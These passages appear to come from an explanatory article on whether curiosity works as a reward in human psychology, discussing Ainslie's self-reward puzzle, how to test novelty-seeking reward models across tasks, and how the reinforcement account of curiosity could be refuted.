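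George Ainslie, a psychiatrist, suggests that any reward for information should affect behaviour as other rewards do, vary in its effect over time, and depend on some kind of appetite. He also asks why people don't reward themselves whenever they like. A solitaire player could claim a win at any moment, but cheating makes the win worthless, so she waits for the cards to produce a real one. Curiosity seems to work similarly. The woman at the bus stop could make up an answer about time zones, but it wouldn't satisfy her. Murayama and Jach agree that these requirements deserve more research and say that little is known about most of them.

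### How a reward model can fail

A reward model is testable if researchers fix the size of the reward, and how strongly people seek it, before looking at the choices they want to predict. For example, researchers could use a person's first 40 choices to estimate how strongly they seek novelty, then use that estimate to predict the next 40.

The novelty model predicted the choices of new people, but they were exploring the same pictures. Predicting choices in a different task is a harder test. If novelty is a stable reward, a person who seeks it strongly among pictures should also seek it when choosing games or books. If the model needs a new weight for novelty in every task, it describes behaviour without explaining much of it.

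Murayama and Jach use multiplication to show how an experiment can distinguish between mechanisms that produce the same result. Someone could work out 7 × 12 by adding sevens one at a time or by adding 7 × 10 to 7 × 2. Repeated addition should take longer as the second number grows, so timing people would reveal which method they use. The random pictures had a similar purpose in research on curiosity, because most theories predict that people will explore, but only some predict that they will keep returning to a place where there is nothing left to learn.

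Some reward models have already failed tests of this kind. The lottery experiments, for example, counted against a reward that depends only on bits of surprise. But a researcher can always replace the failed formula with another and still claim that knowledge is rewarding.

The general theory is easier to refute by testing its claim that people learn to search more for the kinds of answer that have satisfied them. If people kept searching equally for satisfying and disappointing kinds, even after many answers of each, they might still be curious, but reinforcement would not explain why.
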